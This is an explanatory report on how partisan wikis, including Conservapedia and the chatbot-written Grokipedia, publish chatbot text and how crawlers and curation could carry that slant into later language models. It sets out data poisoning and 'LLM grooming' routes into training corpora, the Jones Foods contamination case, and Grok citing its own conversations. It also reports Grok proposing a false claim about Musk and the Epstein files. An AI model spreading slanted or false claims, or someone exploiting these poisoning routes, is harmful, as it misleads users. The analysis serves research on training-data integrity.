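# Partisan Wikis That Quote Chatbots, and Whether Their Text Can Slant Later AI Models

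## From wiki page to language model: the suspected route

Partisan wikis are online encyclopedias written to present a political, religious or ideological point of view, sometimes an extremist one. Some now quote chatbot answers or cite them as sources, and on others a chatbot writes the articles. The pages are public, so programs that gather text for AI companies can copy them. A later chatbot could therefore learn from a slanted account that an earlier one produced.

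In a hypothetical case, an editor of a nationalist wiki asks a chatbot to list the ways in which an old border treaty betrayed the northern villages. The chatbot returns six accurate grievances. It repeats the editor's word "betrayed" and leaves out what the villages gained, because the editor did not ask about that. The wiki prints the answer without the question, under a heading like "Even artificial intelligence admits the betrayal". Months later, a program copies the page, and a company trains a new model on text that includes the copy. When a student asks the new model a neutral question about the treaty, its answer leans towards betrayal. The slant comes from framing, meaning the selection, emphasis and wording that tilt an account even where each stated fact is true, so checking the six grievances one by one would not find it.

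### How a model learns from text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model processes an enormous collection of text, called the corpus, and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to get better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives in the way that similar text in the corpus tended to continue. This makes it poorly suited to conversation, since it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

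Fine-tuning is further training, usually on example conversations, that turns a base model into an assistant. Anthropic (2026) similarly describes pretraining its current Claude models on large and diverse datasets, then using "substantial post-training" (the usual name for everything after pretraining) to make an effective assistant. Olmo 3, an openly documented model, also went through a "midtraining" stage between the two. According to its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), a little over a fifth of the 100 billion tokens in that stage came from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages. A wiki page that scored well enough could in principle turn up in both pretraining and midtraining.

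A successor model is any later model, from the same developer or another, whose corpus may include an earlier model's output. Developers include some of that output deliberately. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists synthetic text from language models alongside Common Crawl and pages from the company's own crawler. Synthetic text can carry one model's output to another without a wiki, while the suspected wiki route is through the crawled pages.

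### Five steps

1. Publication: the wiki's operators put the text on a page that anyone can open.
2. Crawling: a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, copies the page. Common Crawl runs one, and AI companies run their own. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt, and in Anthropic's *model training notice* the company promises that its crawler, ClaudeBot, respects the file and does not enter password-protected pages. Web design matters too. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, a 2026 audit of Common Crawl by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, points out that the archive's crawler does not run JavaScript, so a page that loads its text that way arrives as an empty shell.
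3. Curation: developers extract plain text from the saved pages, delete duplicates and filter the rest. They may block particular addresses, drop pages that are very short or repetitive, and use a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents so that developers can discard the low scorers.
4. Pretraining: the surviving copy joins what may be trillions of other tokens, and it has to change the base model's predictions enough to matter.
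5. Fine-tuning: the change has to outlast the training that turns the base model into an assistant, which may teach the model to handle contested questions quite differently.

A failure at any step stops the text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put the part of the route that ends at the corpus into a formula:

$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable})$$

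The formula models an outsider who plants comments on other people's websites, so its first factor is the chance that a page accepts the planted text. A wiki's operators own their pages, so for them that chance is one. The other two factors are the chance that the text appears in what the crawler and the extraction software deliver, and the chance that it then survives the filters. Because the factors multiply, a low value for any of them lowers the result. If a crawler captured half of a wiki's pages and the filters kept a tenth of those (invented numbers), one page in twenty would reach the corpus.

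Crawling and curation each either include a page or leave it out. Pretraining and fine-tuning affect how strongly the page influences the model. They can weaken that influence without removing it, and a model can show no trace of a page that was in its training corpus.

### Poisoning, contamination and laundering

Deliberate poisoning means placing text where developers will collect it for training, to change how the trained model behaves. Graf and colleagues describe an attacker who may treat later models as a way to reach their users, and may want those models to repeat particular claims, narratives or recommendations. "LLM grooming", a phrase common in press coverage, means seeding the web with falsehoods for AI systems to pick up. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) class it as a form of data poisoning in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*.

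Incidental contamination is unwanted text reaching a corpus without anyone intending to affect a model. The editor with the treaty is an example, since she writes for her readers and may never have thought about crawlers. Anthropic documented a case from its own research in the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing. An early snapshot of the model sometimes mentioned Jones Foods, a fictional factory-farming chicken company, as though it had been involved in the model's training. Researchers had invented the company's role for a set of experiments, and about 150,000 public transcripts of those experiments had entered the pretraining data without the instructions that explained the fiction. Further training removed most, but not all, of the behaviour.

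In this case, chatbot text reached the web, lost its context and resurfaced in a successor model, much as people suspect could happen with wikis. The exposure was much heavier than a few quotations scattered across an encyclopedia would provide. Anthropic believes the dataset's size contributed, as did its distinctive format, which resembled the one the company used later in training.

A claim is laundered when sources that look neutral repeat it and its partisan origin is lost. With chatbot quotations this can happen early, because the wiki's view of the treaty is now attributed to a chatbot whose maker has no stake in the border. It can happen again when a blog copies the passage without mentioning the wiki. An article in Lawfare describes this pattern in state disinformation, where a story saturates fringe outlets and spreads into the wider web, and AI systems that summarise the web end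 up reinforcing it. Laundering can happen without a plan, but marketers and propagandists also do it deliberately and call the tactic "trading up the chain". It matters most at the curation step, because a filter that blocks the wiki's address doesn't block the blog's copy.

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to predict the words on the page, so the same words in the same corpus produce the same adjustment whoever posted them. Intent does matter for blame, since somebody who floods the web to influence future models has attempted a kind of sabotage, while an editor who pastes in a flattering answer has at worst been careless. Intent can also affect the text itself, because a poisoner may post far more copies or choose wording that passes the filters, but a hobbyist who happened to do the same would have the same effect on the model.

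### Training and retrieval

A chatbot can also repeat a wiki's account without having been trained on it. In retrieval, it fetches web pages while answering a question and draws on them, without any change to its weights. OpenAI runs separate programs for training and retrieval. GPTBot collects pages that may go into training, OAI-SearchBot finds pages for ChatGPT's search features, and ChatGPT-User may visit a page when a user asks a question. A wiki can allow one and block another, but if it allows both training and search, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both.

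The two routes differ in speed and remedy. A page can appear in retrieved answers soon after it goes online, and a company can stop this by blocking the site. Text absorbed in training appears only in models trained after the crawl, and blocking the site then doesn't remove it from those models. DFRLab calls a full retraining the only fix. That seems too strong, since some extra training largely stopped Claude Opus 4 from mentioning Jones Foods.

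News reports often confuse training data with the data a chatbot retrieves when it answers a question. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) covers tests by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, of chatbot answers on claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. The headline and opening paragraph place the propaganda in training data, but the NewsGuard sentence that Meduza quotes further down is about "retrieved data". The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* makes the same mistake, presenting the network's articles as part of the training data of major chatbots before turning to the same tests.

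Tests of that sort cannot settle the question when the chatbot can use a search engine. A link to the suspect site in the answer suggests retrieval, but does not rule out training as well. Alyukov and colleagues raise another explanation that requires no manipulation. A topic may be a "data void" that good sources barely cover, so a search returns whatever exists. A wiki devoted to obscure grievances is well placed to fill such a void.

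Retrieval can also form a loop, in which a chatbot's output goes onto the web and returns to a chatbot through a search. In July 2025 xAI explained some undesirable answers from its model Grok 4, in a statement that the blogger Simon Willison (2025) quoted. When users asked for its surname, the model, which had none, searched the internet and picked up a viral meme about Grok having called itself "MechaHitler". xAI responded by changing the prompts, the standing instructions that the model receives.

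### Citogenesis

Encyclopedias had a problem with circular sources long before chatbots. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named it in his 2011 xkcd strip *Citogenesis*. In the strip, someone adds a made-up claim to Wikipedia that a future US energy secretary designed the scroll lock key in a college project. A rushed writer repeats it. Readers flag the claim for review, and an editor searches the web, finds the writer's piece and cites it. More careful writers then repeat the claim because it has a source.

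This has happened on Wikipedia. In 2009 someone added the wrong release year, 1991, to its article on the Casio F-91W watch, and the BBC repeated it in 2011. Primary sources showed the year was 1989, but the error was hard to remove because the BBC is usually reliable. It stayed until 2019, when a television station's piece on the affair gave editors a source for the correct year.

A chatbot can take the place of the rushed writer. An editor writes on the wiki that the treaty was a betrayal, a later model learns that account in training, another editor asks the model about the treaty, and the wiki cites the answer as independent support. The Casio error left a dated edit and a dated news article, so people could work out which came first. An answer generated from a model's weights has no such record of its source. A chatbot's agreement with a partisan wiki also doesn't prove that the model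 learned the view there, since the question may have been leading or the view may be common across the web.

### Which links have direct evidence

| Step | Direct evidence | Still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The wiki pages, which anyone can read | Which unlabelled passages came from a chatbot |
| Crawling | Common Crawl's archive, which anyone can search | What AI companies' own crawlers copied |
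| Curation | Simulations by Graf and colleagues with open filtering tools | How closed developers' filters treat a partisan wiki |
| Pretraining | Small models that Graf and colleagues trained on known amounts of slanted text; DFRLab's recall tests on a large base model | How far one wiki's pages shift a large commercial model |
| Fine-tuning | Further tests by Graf and colleagues on the same small models after tuning | Whether a commercial assistant keeps a slant that came from a wiki |

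The entries in the middle column come from different texts, filters and models. No study has followed one wiki's chatbot quotations through all five steps, so the complete route is an inference from parts that researchers have examined separately. Outsiders cannot trace it much more completely for closed models. Anthropic reports more than ten trillion tokens of text in the training data of Claude Opus 5, but it describes the crawled sources by type and names no individual site. One type, "predominantly text-based reference sites", would fit an encyclopedia.

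## How partisan wikis publish chatbot text

Chatbot text reaches partisan wikis in four ways. Editors can quote an answer as evidence of the chatbot's bias, or as an authority, on the grounds that even a machine reached their conclusion. They can also use an answer as the source for a statement in an article, with or without saying so, or have a chatbot write the whole article. A crawler copies an answer along with the text around it. Depending on the use, that text may condemn the answer, endorse it or give no sign that a chatbot produced it.

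### Conservapedia's exhibits

Conservapedia is an American right-wing encyclopedia. According to WBUR's *What is Conservapedia?* (2024), it was founded by Andrew Schlafly, a son of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, and many on the right have treated it as a reliable source. Its article *ChatGPT* reproduces the chatbot's output in two places. The copy on EncycloSearch, a mirror site, dates from May 2025, and editors may have changed the original since. Crawlers can also find the text on the mirror.

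The longer passage appears under the heading "Sample prompt". Somebody asked ChatGPT for an article on Joe Biden in the style of "Conservapedia", and the page prints the request and the full reply, a little over 300 words in five paragraphs. The reply begins by correctly giving Biden's number in the line of presidents and the date he took office. The rest accuses him of pandering to the left, appeasing Iran and China and silencing conservatives, and it ends by urging conservatives to oppose him. The reply wrongly blames Biden for removing Donald Trump from social media, since Twitter and Facebook suspended Trump's accounts nearly two weeks before Biden became president.

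Conservapedia's editors don't correct the reply or vouch for it. They present it more to show that ChatGPT can imitate a particular site than to show that it is biased. A reader who sees the request knows why the reply is so one-sided. If someone copied only the five paragraphs, the copy would look like an ordinary Conservapedia article, and nothing in the wording would show that a user had asked for the slant.

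The imitation is weak evidence that ChatGPT had already trained on Conservapedia. The site's name indicates its politics, and a model could have put the reply together from conservative opinion columns. If ChatGPT had trained on the site, the page would record most of a loop from wiki to model and back.

The editors offer the shorter passage as proof of bias. They write that many ChatGPT answers start with a reasonably factual paragraph and follow it with a liberal one. Their one example comes from a query about Donald Trump, dated in a footnote to about 12:40 a.m. on 23 April 2023. The paragraph they quote is an accurate summary of Trump's two impeachments by the House, the charges, and his acquittal by the Senate both times. The editors object to how prominently it appears in the answer, and they think it reads like the work of a political opponent.

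This complaint about framing could be fair, but a single answer can't settle it. The editors could have asked ChatGPT about Bill Clinton, whom the House also impeached. If it had left his impeachment to the end of its answer, or out of it, they would have had a case. They don't report making this comparison.

The two passages also slant in opposite directions. The attack on Biden fits the wiki's outlook, while the editors quoted the paragraph on Trump to reject it. When a page quotes a chatbot to expose its supposed bias, a crawl can therefore pick up some of that bias from a site that otherwise leans the other way. Five web searches found no other Conservapedia page that quotes a chatbot, so the practice may be rare there, though such searches can easily miss a page.

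### The chatbot as an authority

In the border-treaty example, the editor printed a chatbot's answer as support for her own view. No real wiki page of that kind has turned up, but an opinion article in Crisis Magazine, *ChatGPT and the Return of God*, is a close parallel. It retells a conversation in which the YouTuber Alex O'Connor questioned ChatGPT about a necessary, eternal being with a will. He asked what people most often call such a being, and ChatGPT answered "God". It also answered yes when he asked whether God's existence was a fact, "based on the reasoning we followed".

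On his podcast, the philosopher William Lane Craig marvelled at the exchange, but he also noticed that ChatGPT had assumed the principle of sufficient reason, which here means that anything that might not have existed must have an explanation. Atheists often reject that principle, so much of the conclusion was already in the premises. The words "based on the reasoning we followed" make the conclusion conditional on those premises, but a short quotation would most likely omit that condition and leave only ChatGPT's statement that God exists.

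Several well-known wikis have not been checked for chatbot text, including the far-right Metapedia, the Marxist-Leninist ProleWiki, and RationalWiki, which began as a sceptics' answer to Conservapedia. Ruwiki has not been checked either. Prospect describes it as a pro-Russian "fork" of Wikipedia, meaning a separate encyclopedia that uses Wikipedia's open material as a template. Any of these sites might quote chatbots often or never.

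Nobody has published a full count of chatbot text on partisan wikis, and unlabelled text would be hard to count. A wiki's edit history records who added a paragraph and when, but not whether that person wrote it or pasted it from a chatbot.

### Grokipedia, where the chatbot writes the articles

On 27 October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) launched Grokipedia, an alternative to Wikipedia written by the company's chatbot, Grok. Musk had attacked Wikipedia as an extension of "legacy media propaganda" and promised the whole truth instead. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta compares the project to a sports team that stops haranguing the referees and builds a parallel league with its own rulebook. xAI presents Grokipedia as the less biased encyclopedia, so whether it counts as a partisan wiki depends on the content of its articles.

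Some of the people Grokipedia covers have checked their own entries. Savage (2026), a New York Times reporter, found in *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* that the basics of his biography were accurate and apparently copied, with light rewording, from Wikipedia and his own web pages. He also found the entry full of disinformation, which he attributed to a mandate to present a conservative viewpoint. Though critical overall, Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, said the AI is good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet. People who look themselves up can spot errors that others would miss, but they are a tiny and unusual sample.

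The borrowing from Wikipedia was no secret. Paoli (2025), in *Elon Musk’s ‘Grokipedia’ cites Wikipedia as a source*, reported it the day after the launch. To measure it, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded 883,858 of the 885,279 articles within three days of the launch and compared them with Wikipedia's. They cut each article into overlapping chunks of 250 tokens and had a small model turn every chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two chunks with embeddings $a$ and $b$ is then the cosine of the angle between them:

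$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction.

Of the articles, 56% carried a notice that they adapted Wikipedia's text under its licence. Their similarity to the Wikipedia originals averaged 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the rest. Some articles without the notice also copied whole sentences. The entry on the Mejia power station in India, for example, repeated Wikipedia's error "Commissioned on 1996".

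Grok rewrote articles on contested subjects more heavily than others. Triedman and Mantzarlis looked at 2,056 articles that Wikipedia lists as controversial and found that 93% lacked the notice, compared with about 44% of all articles. They suspect that xAI gave Grok different prompts for controversial articles and the rest. One of the controversial articles is about masculism. Wikipedia's version cites scholars who call the movement anti-feminist or misogynist, while Grokipedia's says that the movement's core claims rest on "verifiable statistics rather than ideology alone".

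Embeddings are an imprecise way to find slant. Triedman and Mantzarlis acknowledge that two passages can score as nearly identical even when a single changed word alters how an event comes across. The treaty editor's use of "betrayed" might hardly affect the score. High similarity to Wikipedia therefore doesn't guarantee that an article kept Wikipedia's framing.

### What Grokipedia cites, including Grok

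Wikipedia's editors keep a list of sources whose reliability they have often debated, and have blacklisted some of them. Among Grokipedia articles without the Wikipedia notice, 11.7% cited at least one blacklisted source, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Triedman and Mantzarlis also counted 42 citations in Grokipedia to Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, and 34 to the conspiracy site InfoWars, while Wikipedia had none to either.

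Those last two numbers are very small compared with the site's tens of millions of citations, but how the articles handle such sources may matter more. Grok's entry on a conspiracy theory about deaths around the Clintons cited InfoWars twice and repeated its case for suspicion without mentioning InfoWars's record. Readers, and any model trained on the entry, get the claim without the usual warning.

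Wikipedia's list also reflects the judgment of its editors, whom Musk accuses of bias, so Triedman and Mantzarlis repeated the comparison with reliability scores that other researchers had combined from several expert ratings of news sites. The lowest-scoring sites' share of citations was three times as large on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Neither set of ratings covers most of the sources the two encyclopedias cite.

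Some of the citations are to Grok itself. People can share their Grok conversations on X, Musk's social network, through public links. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations to such links and another 232 to posts by Grok's account, @grok. Their figures imply more than 40 million citations in total, so roughly one in 40,000 linked to a Grok conversation.

The main example is the entry on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium. Its first section says that he governed in the aftermath of a 1999 dioxin contamination scandal, which had damaged trust in Belgian institutions. The source is a shared conversation that began with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok gave a long answer that mentioned the scandal and ended by describing the dirt as "some solid, some speculative".

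The statement about the scandal is defensible. The contamination came to light under the previous government, just before the election that brought Verhofstadt to power, and the sentence also credits his government with focusing on recovery. But the scandal reached the top of his biography because a stranger had asked Grok for dirt, and readers see that request only if they click through to the conversation. The article also omits Grok's warning that some of the material was speculative.

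Triedman and Mantzarlis suggest that Grokipedia "may be engaging in" what they call "LLM auto-citogenesis". A user gets a language model to produce text on another site, and the same model, or a closely related one, then uses that text as a source for an encyclopedia article. In the xkcd version of citogenesis, a careless human writer had to repeat the claim, whereas here a chatbot both supplies the claim and writes the article that cites it. The whole process can take only days because the model doesn't need to be retrained between the two steps.

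It also lets outsiders influence Grokipedia. Anyone on X can ask Grok a loaded question and share the answer, which Grokipedia may then cite. Nothing suggests that the person who asked about Verhofstadt intended this, but someone who did could have followed the same steps.

The count covers links at launch. It doesn't measure how many of the 1,050 claims were wrong or how many had good support elsewhere. It also excludes text that Grok took from earlier chatbot answers without citing them.

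### Measuring the slant

Nearly all of this research measures Grokipedia's slant relative to Wikipedia, which may have a slant of its own. In an early study, *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (January 2026), Eibl and colleagues ran a text classifier on six pairs of articles, too few to represent a site of Grokipedia's size. According to the summary in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), both encyclopedias framed their subjects mostly from the left, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia.

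Vlahos and colleagues used 1,394 pairs, all about people who served in a national government between 2016 and 2023. They assigned each politician the scores experts had given that person's party on nine issues, including economic policy, immigration and LGBT equality. Four language models then rated every article from −2 (strongly biased against the person) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). Ignoring the sign gives an article's distance from neutral. The averages were as follows.

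| Model giving the rating | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Grok 4 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Like the other models, Grok rated Grokipedia further from neutral than Wikipedia, although by the smallest margin, so the result is hard to dismiss as rival models' bias against a competitor.

The direction of the bias depended on the politician's party. On Grokipedia, politicians' ratings were 0.22 points more favourable for each standard deviation their party was further right on economics, while on Wikipedia economic position made no reliable difference. Politicians from parties that support LGBT equality were rated slightly less favourably on Grokipedia and slightly more favourably on Wikipedia. These shifts are modest on a scale from −2 to +2.

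The amount of bias measured depends heavily on which model does the rating. Claude rated only a quarter of the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87% of them neutral. Vlahos and colleagues did not check any of the ratings against human readers. They also took their definition of neutrality from Wikipedia's own policy, which might have favoured Wikipedia. When they removed the definition and reran 100 pairs, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same, so this problem seems minor.

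Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, studied the biographies of 1,614 American politicians, from Andrew Jackson to members of the current Congress. Their classifier reads one sentence at a time and estimates the probability that its author supports conservatives, and separately that its author supports liberals. An article's lean is the average difference between the two, and the shift is the gap between the encyclopedias:

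$$\text{lean}=\text{mean}\big[P(\text{supports conservatives})-P(\text{supports liberals})\big]$$

$$\text{shift}=\text{lean}_{\text{Grokipedia}}-\text{lean}_{\text{Wikipedia}}$$

Koch and Posztos found that in February 2026, Grokipedia's biographies of the most liberal politicians leaned further left than Wikipedia's, while its biographies of the most conservative leaned further right. They compared the biographies with DW-NOMINATE scores, which place members of Congress on a left–right scale from about −1 to +1 according to their votes. Across the 1,022 politicians who had a score, the biographies leaned further right as the score rose, with a slope of 0.437 on Grokipedia and 0.210 on Wikipedia, so the distance between the two ends was roughly twice as large on Grokipedia. Party figures alone could suggest that Grokipedia favours one party, because 89% of Republican biographies leaned further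 right there than on Wikipedia, compared with 53% of Democratic ones, whose average shift was close to zero.

The stretch is lopsided, however. The line that Koch and Posztos fitted to the shifts, for a politician with voting score $x$, is

$$\text{shift}\approx 0.067+0.227x$$

This gives a shift of about 0.18 to the right for a firm conservative at $x=0.5$, but only about 0.05 to the left for an equally firm liberal at $x=-0.5$. The shift is zero at $x\approx-0.3$, well within the Democratic range, so an exact centrist also moves right. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia amplifies ideology and doesn't favour a party, but their equation is consistent with both amplification and a general tilt to the right in biographies of American politicians. The tilt does not extend to biographies in general, since the average shift across all 98,013 matched pairs was only 0.002.

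They also tested whether Grokipedia favours Musk's political allies. Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. With only 27 politicians in one group and 31 in the other, a difference that small could easily be chance, so the test rules out a large advantage for Musk's candidates but not a small one.

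A more basic problem, which Koch and Posztos concede, is that the classifier cannot distinguish taking a side from describing somebody's position. Their opening example shows this. Both encyclopedias report that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed an anti-abortion law in 2019, but Grokipedia begins the sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier's probability that the author supports conservatives was close to zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost exactly one for Grokipedia's. Yet DeWine has long opposed abortion, and a neutral writer might well mention it. "Pro-life" is the movement's own name for itself, so the wording leans a little, but not enough to justify such a large difference. Some of Grokipedia's steeper slope may come from biographies that devote more words to what politicians believe.

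They guess that Grok writes about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. This would fit Vlahos and colleagues' finding that a party's ideology seemed to affect the portrayal of its politicians more on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. It fits less well with the cooler treatment of politicians from socially liberal parties. The two studies cover different countries and test for different problems, and an article can have one problem without the other. One study tests whether an article flatters its subject, and the other tests whose side its author seems to be on.

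Together, the studies provide decent evidence that Grokipedia's political biographies lean further right than Wikipedia's, especially those of conservatives. They provide weaker evidence of how large the difference is, and little evidence about the millions of entries on other subjects. Based on this evidence, Grokipedia's political articles place it among partisan wikis, regardless of what xAI intended.

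### How Grokipedia changes

Readers cannot edit Grokipedia directly, but they can highlight a passage and suggest a change, which Grok accepts or rejects. PolitiFact complained that outsiders could not tell whether a human or Grok was correcting the errors. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University examined the site's public record of edits, and CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reported the results in February. By then Grok was making more than three-quarters of the suggestions. It accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people.

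Grok's editorial judgment is unreliable, even though some of its rejections look reasonable. It proposed adding a dispute with a Fox News host to the entry on the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, then rejected its own proposal, calling the dispute a minor personal conflict. But on 31 January 2026, it proposed that Musk's entry say the Epstein files had never mentioned him, one day after the release of a batch that mentioned him several times.

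Editing on Grokipedia then stopped. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, noticed that some suggested edits had waited more than six weeks for a decision, when the usual wait had been a few minutes. To test whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, they submitted a routine update saying that SpaceX had listed its shares on the stock market, but it also went undecided. They then checked 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decisions after about 24 April, with 13,002 suggestions still in the queue. To see whether xAI was changing articles without using the queue, they compared archived copies of some 480 pages from before and after that date and found no changes to the article text.

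They also found that the edit record was unreliable. Grok, or somebody at xAI, seems to have rewritten much of the encyclopedia on 14 March. Each suggestion is tied to a highlighted passage, and where the rewrite had changed that passage, the site relabelled accepted suggestions as rejected. The entry on the actress Prunella Scales had ten approved edits from launch week, nine of which later appeared as rejected, although their content seemed to be in the article. Anyone trying to trace how a slanted sentence got into Grokipedia would have to work from this record.

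The slant remained after the rewrite. Koch and Posztos collected one set of biographies in February and another in November. The average shift for the same Republicans was 0.126 in February and 0.125 in November, while the shift for Democrats was near zero both times.

Thirteen users made nearly 40,000 of the human requests that DiResta and Robertson examined, or 42.6% of the total. DiResta and Robertson describe these users as committed to improving the site, but also report that others tried to bias entries politically. Before the halt, the system approved or implemented about three-quarters of the suggestions that users had filed as factual updates. An organised group might have had a good chance of slanting entries by presenting its changes as factual updates, although nobody has tested this.

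The halt lasted about five months. On 30 September, CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that Grok had begun to recheck some entries and process users' suggestions again. A day later, IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) reported a new version with a redesigned page of recent edits. The site had kept serving its articles during the halt, by then about six million, so a crawler that visited in May and again in August would have collected the same mistakes twice.

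## How wiki pages get into web crawls

According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its archive is a sample of the web that generally doesn't contain any site in full. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) puts a single monthly crawl at two to three billion addresses. A wiki with 50,000 articles might have a few thousand of them in one crawl and a partly different few thousand in the next. Whether the crawler picks up a particular chatbot quotation therefore depends partly on luck and partly on the wiki's links and software. The published selection rules include nothing about a wiki's politics.

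### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, works from a private database of web addresses. Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl described how it picks from them when Thrush (2022) asked on Common Crawl's mailing list, in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. New addresses come from the previous crawl, from a small side crawl that runs just before each main one, and from sitemaps, files in which sites list their own pages. Common Crawl deletes an address if CCBot hasn't come across it for 13 months.

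To draw up the list for the next crawl, the software works in four steps:

1. It takes each page's ranking score, adds a little for every day since CCBot last fetched the page, and adds more if CCBot has never seen it.
2. It subtracts a little for every day since CCBot last came across the address, and a set amount if the page was missing or unchanged at the last visit.
3. It skips every page whose total falls below a threshold.
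4. It sorts each site's remaining pages by score and takes them from the top until it reaches the site's limit.

A wiki's new articles therefore start with an advantage, while an article that nobody has edited since the last visit loses points.

The limit differs from site to site. Stegrell (2023), in *Mixture of questions*, learned from Nagel that it depends on a domain's rank by harmonic centrality, a measure of how close the domain is to all others in the web's network of links:

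$$H(v)=\sum_{u\neq v}\frac{1}{d(v,u)}$$

Here $d(v,u)$ is the number of link hops between domains $v$ and $u$. A domain one hop away adds 1 to the score, and a domain two hops away adds a half. Common Crawl considers this measure harder to manipulate than PageRank, which passes importance along links and which spammers can inflate with networks of fake sites. The formula helps explain why. A thousand fake sites linking to a wiki add at most a thousand to its score, but one link from a well-connected newspaper can bring it within a few hops of millions of domains. A link in a hostile article can help the wiki as much as a link in a friendly one.

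Common Crawl can miss small sites entirely. *A Golden Age*, a 2023 study of how conspiracy-theory sites link to the rest of the web, covered 755 such sites and used Common Crawl pages from before August 2021. It reports that 309 particularly small conspiracy-theory domains, many with only a few dozen pages, were missing from the archive. Common Crawl cautions that highly ranked domains also tend to be under-represented, because its crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt and tries not to overload servers.

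Paris and colleagues model crawling as repeated draws from a changing pool of domains. They estimate that about 40% of the pool is a stable core that every crawl reaches, while the rest come and go. An old wiki with many incoming links probably belongs to the core, although the study doesn't cover particular sites. Even then, CCBot would fetch only some of the wiki's pages in each crawl.

### Why wikis are easy to copy

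Many wikis, including Wikipedia and Conservapedia, run on a free program called MediaWiki. When a visitor requests an article, the wiki's server sends a page whose HTML code already contains the full text. CCBot saves this HTML, so it gets the whole article even though it doesn't run scripts. It can also find articles easily because they link to one another and category pages list them by subject.

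A chatbot answer pasted into an article becomes part of the article's text and is copied with it. The software that turns crawled pages into training text discards images and keeps at most the caption, so a screenshot of the answer would be lost. The treaty editor would therefore be more likely to influence a later model unintentionally if she pasted the answer than if she posted a screenshot.

A wiki's operators can ask Common Crawl not to crawl their site by adding two lines to robots.txt that name its crawler, CCBot, and disallow the whole site. Common Crawl promises to comply. The request doesn't cover copies on other people's sites, and wikis are often copied. For instance, the EncycloSearch copy of Conservapedia's ChatGPT article is on a mirror site with its own robots.txt. Open licences make such mirrors legal, usually on condition that the copy credits the source and keeps the same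 licence.

Some copies reach developers without a crawler. MediaWiki can export a wiki's articles as a single file, called a database dump, and the volunteer group WikiTeam uploads dumps of smaller wikis to the Internet Archive. An open licence makes this material attractive to developers who worry about copyright. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) is an eight-terabyte corpus containing only public-domain and openly licensed text, including encyclopedias. Developers can legally reuse a partisan wiki with a suitable licence as easily as they can reuse Wikipedia.

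Repeated crawling also produces multiple copies of the same page. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million articles by state media, including state-run and public broadcasters, from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open corpora built from Common Crawl. The makers of these corpora removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. Removing those between crawls as well would have left only 58 million of the articles. A wiki article that stays online unchanged for years could likewise appear several times, although step 2 of the selection makes CCBot somewhat less likely to fetch it again.

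### DFRLab's audit

No one has published an audit of how a partisan wiki's pages get into Common Crawl, so the closest comparison is with propaganda sites. In April 2026, DFRLab reported how much material from several Russian and Chinese propaganda operations was in Common Crawl. It then tested whether Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base would reproduce some of that text when given the opening sentence of an article.

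| Material | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda network's English site | 37 pages in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | No adequate test possible, as the model's knowledge ends in December 2023 |
| RT article on "biolabs" in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News | Nearly 10,000 pages by the end of 2023 | Nothing recovered |
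| Articles on Glassbridge sites | Empty shells | Nothing recovered |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | One release almost word for word, and some firms' contact details |

The Pravda network makes crawling easy because its robots.txt file points to a sitemap, which gives crawlers a list of pages. DFRLab thinks CCBot began collecting many more of the network's pages in late 2024 because the domain had become more valuable, which would fit a rise in the link ranking. Even so, the site grew much faster than the archived part of it.

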